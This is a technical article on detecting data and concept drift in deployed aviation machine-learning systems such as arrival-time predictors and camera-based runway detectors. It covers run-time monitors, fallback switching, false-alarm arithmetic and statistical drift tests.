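# Detecting Drift in Deployed Aviation AI and Testing It Under Overload and Attack

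## Aviation systems that use machine learning, and how they go wrong after approval

In machine learning, developers collect examples rather than writing out rules, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the examples closely enough. Aviation has begun to use such models to predict traffic, transcribe radio calls, find runways in camera images and plan maintenance. Approval relies on evidence gathered before a model enters service, but airports, fleets and weather keep changing afterwards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), warned in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or cyber threats. It suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance and data drift after deployment.

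### Where the technology stands

Traffic prediction sits somewhere between trial and routine use. EUROCONTROL, the organisation that manages traffic flow across European airspace, gave some airlines, airports and air traffic services eight months of live access to an arrival-time predictor called PETA, which Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby (2025) describe in *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions*. London Heathrow deployed a machine-learning tool after a study that EUROCONTROL led, according to International Airport Review. In the United States the company Air Space Intelligence is building a traffic tool, SMART, for the Federal Aviation Administration, as Rose (2026) reported in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

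Speech recognition software for air traffic controllers is being tested. It turns a spoken instruction into a command that the controller would otherwise have to type. The German Aerospace Center, DLR, calls its version ready for operational use and has licensed it to the firm EML. According to the European air traffic research partnership SESAR JU, the first planned users are the apron controllers at Frankfurt, who direct aircraft around the parking areas. In August 2025 the Swiss air traffic control provider Skyguide spent two days testing the technical interfaces, and Helmke and Ohneiser (2025) analysed the recordings in *DLR--Skyguide Cooperation Analysis of Data Recordings from August 2025*.

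Camera-based runway detection is still in development. A neural network marks the runway in the image ahead of the aircraft, and the landing system uses that mark to calculate how well the aircraft is lined up. EASA worked with the company Daedalean to try out parts of its draft guidance on one such system.

In collision avoidance, machine learning is still at the research stage. ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, uses precalculated data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that these data are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware. Researchers are therefore trying to compress them with neural networks, which lose some of the content unless another mechanism restores it.

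Engine-health prediction uses sensor readings to estimate how much life a part has left. It is a form of predictive maintenance, which EASA lists among the AI applications the industry is already exploring.

### An arrival-time predictor and a runway detector

Two of these systems sit far apart in how soon anyone can tell whether an output was right.

PETA, the arrival-time predictor, combines three models, each a large collection of small decision trees. Knock-on estimates how late an aircraft will leave because its previous flight arrived late. FADE applies only to flights that flow managers are already holding back, and estimates what their delay will be just before departure. AirborneTime estimates the time from take-off to landing. PETA adds the larger of the two departure delays to the planned time of leaving the stand, then adds a taxi time from EUROCONTROL's existing system and the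 airborne time. The predicted arrival determines how much time the aircraft has before its next flight, so an error at one airport can affect predictions for the aircraft's later flights that day.

Dalmau and colleagues found that PETA beat the existing system in about two thirds of predictions, by an average of 14 minutes, and did worse in the rest, by an average of 7 minutes. Across all predictions, the average net gain was roughly seven minutes.

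An airline can score each of these predictions once the aircraft lands. For a prediction made in the last hour of a flight, the wait is at most an hour. PETA also predicts up to six hours before departure, and to score those early predictions the airline has to wait until departure and then for the whole flight.

On final approach, the pilot or autopilot acts on the runway detector's output within seconds, so there is little time to catch an error. The aircraft may also have no more accurate source of position to check against each camera frame. Engineers can review the recordings after the flight to improve the next version, but that is too late to help with that landing.

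### Why a frozen model still drifts

Developers use a training set to fit the model's parameters, a validation set to tune settings such as the number of layers in a network, and a test set, kept apart from the training data, to measure performance. They then freeze the model, so its parameters stay fixed in service until somebody approves a new version. In online learning, the parameters instead keep changing with operational data. EASA's March 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, covers only models frozen at approval, not online learning. A draft successor, released for comment in June 2026, adds techniques such as reinforcement learning.

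Freezing makes the approved object definite, but it does not make the approved performance permanent. Let *x* stand for everything the model receives about a flight or an image, *y* for the true outcome, *f* for the frozen model and *L* for the size of its error. The average error in a period *t* is then

$$R_t = \sum_x P_t(x) \sum_y P_t(y \mid x)\, L(f(x), y)$$

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how often each outcome follows that input. Freezing the model fixes *f*, but both probabilities can still change. The average error can therefore rise while every parameter stays as the regulator approved it. EASA defines generalisation as the ability to perform well on unseen data, provided those data come from the same distribution as the training set.

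Drift is a lasting change in P(x) or P(y|x) after deployment. In data drift, only P(x) changes. Suppose an arrival predictor is off by 5 minutes in clear weather and by 15 in snow. If snow affects 2 percent of flights, the average error is 5.2 minutes. If it affects 20 percent, the average error is 7.0 minutes, even though snow delays each flight as it did before.

In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome. Suppose an airport opens a new runway, and a flight with the same route, aircraft and wind now takes four minutes longer to land. The inputs look the same as before, but every prediction for that airport is four minutes too short.

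*Time to Retrain?*, a 2024 paper on detecting concept drift, points out that researchers use "data drift" and "concept drift" interchangeably, and that the two are also called "virtual" and "real" concept drift, respectively. This confusion matters in practice because many methods described as detecting concept drift monitor only P(x), on the assumption that both changes happen together. Such a method would miss the new runway. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to run statistical tests on the inputs to detect data drift and on the prediction errors to detect concept drift. But prediction errors can also rise without concept drift, as in the snow example, where the average error rose by about a third.

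The kind of drift an event causes also depends on which inputs the developers chose. If the runway in use is an input, a shift of traffic to a runway with a longer approach is data drift. If it isn't, the same shift appears as concept drift, because flights with the same inputs now take longer. The most important inputs to PETA's AirborneTime model include the two airports, the route distance and the wind speed, but not the runway.

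Improving a model's inputs can also make its predictions worse. Dalmau and colleagues trained PETA on observed weather, although it has to run on forecasts in service. They argue that a model trained on forecasts would have learned the forecasters' habitual errors and might have kept compensating for them after the forecasts improved. That would be concept drift, because the same forecast would then correspond to different weather. Training on observed weather avoids this problem for the weather inputs. But the most important input to AirborneTime is the existing system's estimate of flight time, which the model mostly corrects, and an upgrade to that system could plausibly cause the same problem.

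Nearly all drift in the runway detector is data drift. New approach lights, a scratched lens or a wet surface change how the pictures look, but not whether they show a runway. An exception would be a runway that the airport has turned into a taxiway but not yet repainted. In engine-health models, most drift is concept drift, because the engine itself changes. A vibration level that was harmless in a new engine may mean wear in an old one. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of software models that run alongside a physical machine, lists equipment ageing, sensor degradation and new operating regimes among the causes of concept drift.

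Drift also differs in its timing. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, sorts it into sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring. The line between gradual and incremental is thin, and for aviation three forms will do:

- A new runway layout is sudden. Predictions are sound one day and biased the next, and the airport knows the date in advance.
- A changed fleet is gradual. An airline replaces an old aircraft type one delivery at a time, each delivery shifts P(x) a little, and no single week stands out.
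- Winter is seasonal: it comes, goes and comes back.

Whether winter counts as drift depends on which periods are compared. December differs from July every year but may not differ from the previous December. PETA's training data ran from January 2022 to February 2023 and so included a whole winter. Its test data covered March to June 2023, with no winter months, so the test could have missed a weakness in heavy snow.

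### The conditions a model was built for

EASA asks engineers to define in advance, at two levels, the conditions in which a system should work. The operational domain covers the whole system. For a camera landing aid, it might name the aircraft, the airports and the minimum visibility. The operational design domain, or ODD, covers only the machine-learning part, in finer detail. It might include the distance to the runway, the angle of the sun and the brightness of the image. It gives a range for each parameter, how the values should be distributed within that range, and any dependence between parameters, such as a narrower range of sun angles when the runway is wet. But carmakers, as Werner and colleagues note, use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole system.

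A simple range check detects inputs outside the ODD, but it misses what EASA calls a novelty, an input that satisfies every listed range but still belongs outside the ODD because the engineers left a parameter off the list. For example, a runway with an unfamiliar type of lamp would be a novelty if nobody had specified lamp types. A related term is the out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the training and test data, whether or not it falls within the written ranges. A range check can also miss drift, even when the list is complete, because the mix of images or flights can shift while each one stays within its limits, and concept drift may not change the inputs at all.

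Robustness is the ability to keep the required performance when inputs or conditions are disturbed. EASA includes under it both ordinary generalisation and behaviour in adverse conditions, among them rare cases, out-of-distribution inputs and deliberate attacks. It treats stability as a separate and narrower property, which it states as a formula:

$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

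Stability means that a small change to the input produces only a small change in the output. It is useful, but it does not protect against drift. The arrival predictor at the airport with the new runway may be stable and still be four minutes wrong on every flight.

### Drift, overload and attack

Overload is demand above what the model, its computer, its data feeds or its human users were tested to handle. During overload, the model may be as accurate as ever but give its answer late. EUROCONTROL's system issues a new message about a flight when, for instance, the flight's flow-management delay changes or the airline alters its route. Thunderstorms change many delays and routes at once, so PETA should receive more input just when controllers and airlines most want its predictions.

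An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. EASA gives the example of an image projected onto a runway, which could lead a visual landing aid to alert the pilot to an object that isn't there. In spoofing, the attacker sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real, such as fake satellite-navigation signals, and the model then works correctly on false data. An attacker cannot corrupt a frozen model by feeding it bad data in service, as might happen with online learning. But because a frozen model doesn't change, an input that fools it once will probably keep fooling it until the next version.

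| | Cause | Speed | Does an opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Airports, fleets, weather or sensors change | Overnight to years, and it lasts | No |
| Overload | Demand exceeds the tested capacity | Minutes to hours, and it passes | No |
| Attack | Somebody alters or fakes the inputs | From a single frame or message upwards | Yes |

These differences make a single monitor for all three impractical. In PETA's test data, the airborne-time predictions missed by 3.4 minutes on average, so drift that adds a lasting bias of two minutes would be noticeable only in an average over many landings. Averaging can hide a short attack, however. If a monitor on the runway detector averages the last 10,000 frames, and the camera takes 30 frames a second, a two-second attack affects only 60 of them, or 0.6 percent. Checking each frame separately could catch that attack.

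An attacker who learns a monitor's alarm limit can stay below it, and a faster or more sensitive alarm would not remove this problem. Snow does not adapt to the limit in this way, so alarm records from ordinary operations are poor evidence of how well a monitor will detect an attack. Detecting overload requires different measurements, such as the length of the message queue, the age of the newest data and the time the model takes to answer. These can reveal overload even when every input is ordinary and every output is correct.

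## Checking each input in operation and switching to a fallback

A run-time monitor is a separate function that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the model operates. For the runway detector, the monitor must check each camera frame without access to the runway's true position. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 milliseconds before the next frame arrives.

### One camera frame on final approach

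The monitor first checks whether the aircraft is within the ranges in the ODD, using its position from a satellite-navigation receiver and its roll, pitch and yaw from inertial sensors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives such ranges for a runway detector. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of the approach line on either side, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. If an aircraft two nautical miles from the runway on a clear afternoon is 5 degrees to the left of the approach line, the frame fails the check regardless of what the image looks like.

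Light and visibility are harder to check, because position sensors do not measure them. Dario and colleagues' ODD requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but their images came without weather records, so their monitor did not check those conditions. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, DLR, 2025) describes a simulator under development that varies daylight, rain, snow and fog. Torens and Gupta want to use it to generate scenarios at the edges of an ODD and test monitors there.

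No range in this ODD covers a dirty lens, so the monitor also calculates an out-of-distribution score. This number rises as the frame becomes less like the training data, and the monitor compares it with an alarm limit.

The detector then marks the runway, and the landing system calculates the aircraft's position from the marks. The monitor can compare this position with the one from satellite navigation. The satellite position may be too coarse to land by, but if the two differ by 200 metres, at least one is wrong. The comparison does not show which one, and a spoofed satellite signal could make a good frame fail the check.

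If the frame passes all these checks, the landing system uses it. If the frame fails one, the system can discard it and warn the pilot. If failures continue, the system can stop using the detector and switch to the fallback. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) proposes a warning light for rejected images and a counter showing how many were rejected in the last 30 seconds, both of which the pilot uses to decide whether to abort.

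### Why range checks are easier for tables than for images

Some models receive only a few numbers, each with a physical meaning. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) reproduces an ODD for a collision-avoidance network with six inputs: the time until the aircraft come too close, the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. A monitor can check all six with twelve comparisons. The arrival predictor's inputs, such as route distance and wind speed, are similar.

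Even with tables, checking each input against its own range misses impossible combinations. An arrival predictor may accept both turboprops and 9,000-kilometre routes, but a turboprop on a route that long is probably a data error.

The DLR team used images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, so each image contained about 3.7 million colour values. Each value lies between 0 and 255 whether the camera is pointing at a runway or a hangar wall, so a range check on pixels would reject nothing. The ODD describes features such as fog and runway markings, and no single pixel corresponds to either.

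Torens and colleagues therefore reduce each image to four numbers. Brightness is the average grey level, and saturation is the average strength of colour. Entropy measures how widely the grey levels vary and stands in for contrast. The edge value is the share of pixels where the brightness changes sharply. The monitor can check these numbers as easily as values in a table, but they describe the whole picture and contain little information about the runway, so images of a runway and a motorway in the same light may have nearly the same values.

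### EASA's expected means for inputs outside the domain

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 lists "anticipated means of compliance", methods that the agency expects to accept as evidence. The one for inputs outside the domain, MOC-SA-01-3, contains three means, which an applicant may combine:

- monitoring that detects when an input is outside the ODD of the machine-learning part or the operational domain of the whole system;
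- functions that keep delivering the intended behaviour when the input is outside the ODD;
- functions that keep the operation safe when the input is outside the operational domain.

If an airline's landing system has to work in snow but its runway detector was never trained on snow, a snowy runway is outside the detector's ODD but inside the system's operational domain. The system still has to guide the landing, perhaps by using radio beams from the ground. In fog thicker than the whole system allows, EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its function. EASA then expects the monitor to alert the crew, and expects there to be a procedure that keeps the aircraft safe, such as a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away.

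According to the text, monitoring the boundaries can be fairly simple for tabular data but much more complicated for images. For images, it suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, a function that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It sets no detection rate or false-alarm rate for that function, so the applicant has to justify both.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average training example, allowing for the way the measurements vary together. Let *z* be a list of numbers that describes the image, either simple properties such as brightness or the values inside one of the network's layers, which engineers call features. Let μ be the average of *z* over the training data and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers move together. The distance is

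$$D(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose brightness and saturation usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that is two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. For an image that is two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in saturation, the distance is 8.9. Separate range checks on brightness and saturation would treat the two images alike.

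This score treats the training data as one oval cloud. If the data form two clusters, such as images taken at noon and at dusk, an unfamiliar image that falls between them can lie close to the overall average and get a low score. A score computed from features inside the network can also miss an unusual image, because the network may have learned to ignore the detail that makes it unusual.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. If *E* compresses and *G* rebuilds, the score is

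$$s(x) = \|x - G(E(x))\|^2$$

An autoencoder trained only on images of clear mornings should reconstruct a stormy runway badly, which raises the error score. But the score adds up errors over the whole image, and when the aircraft is far from the airport, the runway fills only a small part of it. The score could be low even if the autoencoder reconstructs the runway badly, as long as it reconstructs the surrounding fields well. Thick fog may also score low, because a nearly uniform grey image is easy to reconstruct.

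Ensemble disagreement requires several models, usually trained from different random starting points. For *M* models with average output f̄, the score is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\|^2$$

The outputs of the models in an ensemble tend to differ on inputs that had few similar examples in the training data. But models trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If all five networks in an ensemble mark the same taxiway as the runway, the disagreement is close to zero even though all five are wrong. Five networks also need about five times as much computing as one, which is a serious problem when each frame must be processed within 33 milliseconds.

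All of these scores can miss a familiar-looking input that the model gets wrong. Dario and colleagues call these in-distribution errors. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), for example, describes a small neural network that estimated how far a simulated taxiing aircraft was from the runway's centreline, so that a controller could steer it. In many runs, the network followed an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than 5 metres from it. Images taken 5 metres off-centre still show an ordinary runway, so a score for unfamiliar images may stay low throughout.

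The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is also common, because a model may work well on an unfamiliar image. These scores cannot replace the statistical tests on accumulated data that reveal drift.

Some monitors instead look inside the model for signs of error. Dario and colleagues tested one called a box-abstraction monitor. They recorded the values in the network's last layer whenever the network correctly found a runway in training, sorted those values into groups, and stored the smallest and largest value in each group as the sides of a box. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

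### Detection and false-alarm rates on runway images

Most of this research uses LARD, a public collection of runway images (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). It consists mainly of synthetic views, with some footage from real landings. Dario and colleagues trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted a detection as correct only if the detector's box around the runway closely overlapped the true one. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images.

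They then ran three monitors in series: the range check on position and attitude, a check on the four image properties, and the box check. They report each result as a share of all images. Dividing by the share that the detector got wrong, or right, gives the detection and false-alarm rates:

| Monitor | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD ranges | 23% | 20% |
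| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Box check on the last layer | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected 20 percent of images at random would also reject about 20 percent of the errors. By that comparison, the range check and the image-property check did almost nothing useful on this test set. The detector was wrong on 22 percent of the images outside the position limits and on 20 percent of those inside. Gains from random rejections would add up in much the same way as the monitors' gains, which nearly add up and which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. The detector was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images that passed all three monitors.

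The image-property check did better on images that the researchers had damaged with noise, fog, blur or extra brightness, each at three strengths. With even the mildest noise, it rejected 99.8 percent of the images, including every one that the detector got wrong. Rejecting almost every image is the right response to a failing camera, although it leaves the aircraft without a detector. But with a medium frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the check found only 16 percent of those errors while rejecting 22 percent of the good images. The box check found 6 percent of the errors under the strongest noise. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

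The successor collection, *LARD 2.0* (2026), adds an "Extended ODD", a band around the original approach cone, and labels its images accordingly, so researchers can measure how quickly a detector gets worse just outside its limits. If the decline is gradual, a warning in that band would make more sense than switching to the fallback immediately.

A check on the geometry of the runway avoids asking whether the image is familiar. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, borrowed it from satellite navigation, where receivers look for one satellite whose signal does not fit the others. Their network marks the four corners of the runway and estimates its own error for each coordinate. The system finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the marks, works out where the corners should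 then appear, and adds up the squared gaps *r*, each relative to the network's estimated error σ:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\frac{r_{x,k}^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2} + \frac{r_{y,k}^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2}\right)$$

Four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting position and attitude uses six degrees of freedom. If the estimated errors are realistic, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with the remaining two degrees of freedom, and it exceeds a limit *t* on a good frame with probability e^(−t/2). A limit of 13.8 gives a false-alarm probability of 0.001.

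To test the check, Valentin and colleagues used 1,261 LARD images and simulated a 184-metre error in the position of the runway's far end. The values of *T* for these faults were clearly separate from those for normal predictions. The models ran at 30 to 60 frames a second on a laptop. The test is good evidence that the check can detect one large, artificial fault, but it does not show how often the check would detect the smaller errors a network makes by itself.

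The false-alarm rate also depends on those estimated errors. The network slightly underestimated its errors, so Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing each σ by about 20 percent. If the true errors were 20 percent larger than estimated and σ were not corrected, the false-alarm probability at a limit of 13.8 would be about 0.008, eight times the intended value.

The check fails when the errors at the corners are correlated. For example, if the system mistakes a taxiway for a runway with the same proportions, the detected corners could fit a plausible aircraft position. Only an independent source, such as satellite navigation, would then reveal the mistake.

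### DLR's flight tests

Torens and colleagues tested ODD monitoring on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. Its neural network checked the landing site for people, represented in the tests by mannequins. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside these limits, and recorded 6,993 images.

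They labelled 587 images by hand. Across all the images, 74 percent of the network's detections were real mannequins, and it found 51 percent of the mannequins. In the images within the ODD, the figures were 96 and 87 percent.

These results probably differ from the runway results because the drone went so far outside the limits. It flew at 80 metres, where people look tiny, with its camera tilted by 45 degrees. Range checks are useful against violations of that size, but they could not have caught the network's failure to detect 13 percent of the mannequins while every parameter was within range.

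On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01. On the flights within the ODD, it never fell below 0.1. Any limit between these two values would have caught every blurred frame without a false alarm on those flights. However, the test covered only one heavy blur over one airfield, and the frosted blur in the LARD experiment shows that the result may not carry over well to other scenes.

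### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A false-alarm probability that looks small for one image can be far too high for a video. Suppose it is 0.001 per frame. A three-minute approach at 30 frames a second contains 5,400 frames, so the average number of false alarms is

$$30 \times 180 \times 0.001 = 5.4$$

If the frames were independent, only about one approach in 200 would pass without a false alarm, so a system that switched to its fallback at the first alarm would almost never complete a landing. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 approaches would require a false-alarm probability of about 0.0000002 per frame. The three LARD monitors together rejected 39 percent of good images. At that rate, they would reject about 2,100 frames per approach.

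One remedy is to switch only after several alarms in a row. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a taxiing system that aborts after a set number of consecutive failed checks. If false alarms are independent from frame to frame, the chance of *k* in a row is 0.001 to the power *k*, so requiring three would reduce false switches to about one in 185,000 approaches.

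But successive frames are not independent. At 70 metres a second, the aircraft moves just 2.3 metres between frames, and the glare or dirt that caused one false alarm is usually still there in the next. Suppose that after one false alarm, the chance of another on the next frame is 0.9. The average number of false alarms is still 5.4, but they come in bursts that average about ten frames, and most bursts are long enough to meet a rule of three.

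| Alarms in a row before switching | False switches per approach, independent frames | False switches per approach, frames in bursts | Shortest wait after the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.54 | none |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.49 | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 0.0000054 | 0.44 | 0.07 s |
| 61 | practically none | 0.001 | 2 s |

When false alarms come in bursts, switching to the fallback after three alarms in a row causes about 80,000 times as many false switches as multiplying the individual alarm probabilities predicts. Reducing false switches to one in 1,000 approaches requires waiting for 61 alarms in a row, or two seconds. An attack that lasted 60 frames would then not trigger the switch.

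The wait is longer if the monitor misses some of the bad frames. If it detects each one with probability *d*, independently of the others, the average number of frames before *k* alarms in a row is

$$\frac{1-d^k}{(1-d)\,d^k}$$

If the rule requires three flagged frames in a row, a monitor that detects 90 percent of bad frames takes about 4 frames on average, or 0.12 seconds, to trigger it. At 50 percent it takes 14 frames, or about half a second. At 20 percent, roughly the rate of each LARD monitor alone, it takes 155 frames, or 5 seconds. Correlation between frames can also lengthen the delay, because a fault that looks normal in one frame will probably look normal in the next.

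Engineers therefore need to count false alarms per approach, using recordings of whole approaches. Dario and colleagues treated each LARD image separately, so their results cannot show how alarms would cluster in flight.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

Run-time assurance lets a system use a model that nobody can fully verify, provided something simpler can take over. The standards body ASTM set out the method in F3269, first for unmanned aircraft. A monitor watches the "complex function", here the neural network. When the network's outputs cross a limit that the designers set in advance, a switch passes control to a recovery function verified by ordinary means.

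The idea is older than machine learning. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the earlier 747. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

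With this design, the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation for the aerospace company Collins, Cofer (2020) asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. If the monitor is itself a neural network, such as an autoencoder, they have to verify it too.

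On the ground, stopping the aircraft can serve as the fallback. Much of the research uses TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a wing-mounted camera. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required it to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Cofer's system for the same kind of task checks the aircraft's distance from the centreline against three other sources, which are satellite navigation, a conventional line-finding program and inertial sensors. It uses whichever estimate is most reliable at the time and then commands normal speed, slow or halt. To provoke errors, Cofer trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Such a check could also catch the network that follows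 an imaginary line, if the independent estimate is accurate to better than 5 metres. But Cofer showed individual runs, which do not give a detection rate.

Slowing down shortens the braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, so half the speed needs only a quarter of the distance. It also gives the network time to recover and avoids some unnecessary stops, which are hazardous because they leave the aircraft standing on a runway.

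Other experiments use the camera image to decide when to intervene. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) trained an autoencoder on clear morning images, then worsened the simulated weather while the aircraft was taxiing. The aircraft braked to a stop when the autoencoder's reconstruction error rose too high. The system avoided failures with few unnecessary stops, but heavy weather is a fairly easy test because the change is obvious.

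*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) instead trains its detector to predict whether an image would lead the whole system to fail. This matters more than the size of the error, because an error of one metre may be harmless near the centreline but take the aircraft off the runway near the edge. However, the training labels depend on a model of how the aircraft moves, so the detector inherits any mistakes in that model.

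### Time for a safe switch

A switch is safe only if it finishes before the danger arrives:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{take over}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

The monitor needs time to raise the alarm, the pilot or backup needs time to take control, and the manoeuvre needs time to work. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* puts the time a human needs to take control at three seconds or more, based on vehicles travelling at 30 miles an hour. Its monitor therefore forecasts at least three seconds ahead whether the aircraft will stray too far from the centreline.

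An aircraft on approach at 70 metres a second, descending at 3 degrees, covers 210 metres and loses 11 metres of height in those three seconds. With the two-second wait from the rule of 61 alarms, it loses 18 metres before the pilot begins to act, and more before it starts to climb. A fault that begins below that height leaves no time for this fallback, so the designers would have to accept more false alarms there or use an automatic backup.

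An automatic backup still takes time to calculate. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a safety filter for a simulated taxiing aircraft, takes about 0.032 seconds per step on a desktop processor from 2015. At 30 frames a second, that barely fits between frames, even without counting the detector's running time.

ASTM F3269 leaves much of this to the designer. Torens and colleagues point out that the 2021 version gives only general guidance on where to set the switching limits. They also find little in it on how the method fits with assurance levels, the degrees of rigour required in aviation, depending on how serious a failure would be.

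The designers must also decide whether the network may take control again after a switch to the fallback. If it can return as soon as one frame looks good, the system may switch back and forth between the two. If it cannot return, one false switch leaves the aircraft without its runway detector for the rest of the approach. In the example with bursts and a rule of three, a false switch would happen on about 35 percent of approaches. Fog or low sun could affect many aircraft within minutes, and their go-arounds could then overload the air traffic controllers who are part of the fallback.

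## Statistical tests for slow changes in data and errors

A run-time monitor that checks inputs one at a time will miss most slow drift. At the airport with the new runway, one landing four minutes later than predicted is ordinary, but an average of four minutes late over a hundred landings suggests drift. Drift detectors therefore combine data from many flights. Some compare a recent batch with a reference batch, and others keep a running total that grows as evidence of a change accumulates.

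### Comparing recent flights with a reference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, compares the distribution of one input, such as route distance, in two batches. Let F(x) be the share of flights in a batch with a distance of at most *x*. The test finds the largest gap between the two batches:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

With *n* reference flights, *m* recent ones and an accepted false-alarm probability α, it raises an alarm when

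$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

For an airport with 100 landings a day, comparing two days of recent landings with 10,000 reference flights at an α of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.097. If 30 percent of the reference flights came from within 500 kilometres and 45 percent of the recent ones did, the gap is at least 0.15 and the test raises an alarm.

The KS test is poor at detecting changes in rare conditions. If snow affects 2 percent of flights after affecting none, the gap between the two cumulative distributions cannot exceed 0.02, and the test needs about 8,600 recent flights, or 86 days of landings, to detect it. Very large batches make the test too sensitive. With a million flights in each batch, a gap of 0.002 is enough to trigger an alarm, although a change that small rarely matters.

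The population stability index, PSI, comes from credit scoring. Engineers divide the values of an input into bins and compare each bin's share of the reference flights, *p*, with its share of the recent ones, *q*:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If the share of flights in snow rises from 2 to 20 percent, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.45, above the customary limit of 0.2. PSI does not detect changes within a bin. It also does not account for how far apart the bins are, so a move from light to moderate wind can count as much as a move from light wind to a gale. An empty bin makes the logarithm infinite, so programs usually replace the zero with a small number, and the result depends on the number chosen.

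Both measures examine one input at a time, so they miss changes in how inputs combine. An airline might swap the aircraft on its short and long routes. The share of each aircraft type and each distance could stay the same while every pairing changed. Maximum mean discrepancy, MMD, can detect such a swap because it compares whole flights. It uses a kernel *k*, a function that is 1 for identical flights and approaches 0 for very different ones:

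$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are flights from the reference batch, and *y* and *y′* are recent ones. The result is large when flights resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch. To set the limit, a program repeatedly shuffles the two batches together and records how large the result becomes by chance.

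MMD's results depend heavily on how the kernel measures distance between flights. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 inputs and shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. MMD detected almost none of these changes, while the KS test detected the larger ones on up to 90 percent of days. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applied MMD to internal values from four neural networks, and it detected all 120 shifts as soon as its window of 100 examples was full.

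The difference probably comes from the scales of the inputs. Singh describes no rescaling, and one column of those census records contains values in the hundreds of thousands, so a difference of 20 years in age is a tiny distance by comparison. An arrival predictor has the same problem if one input is a distance in metres and another is a wind speed in knots.

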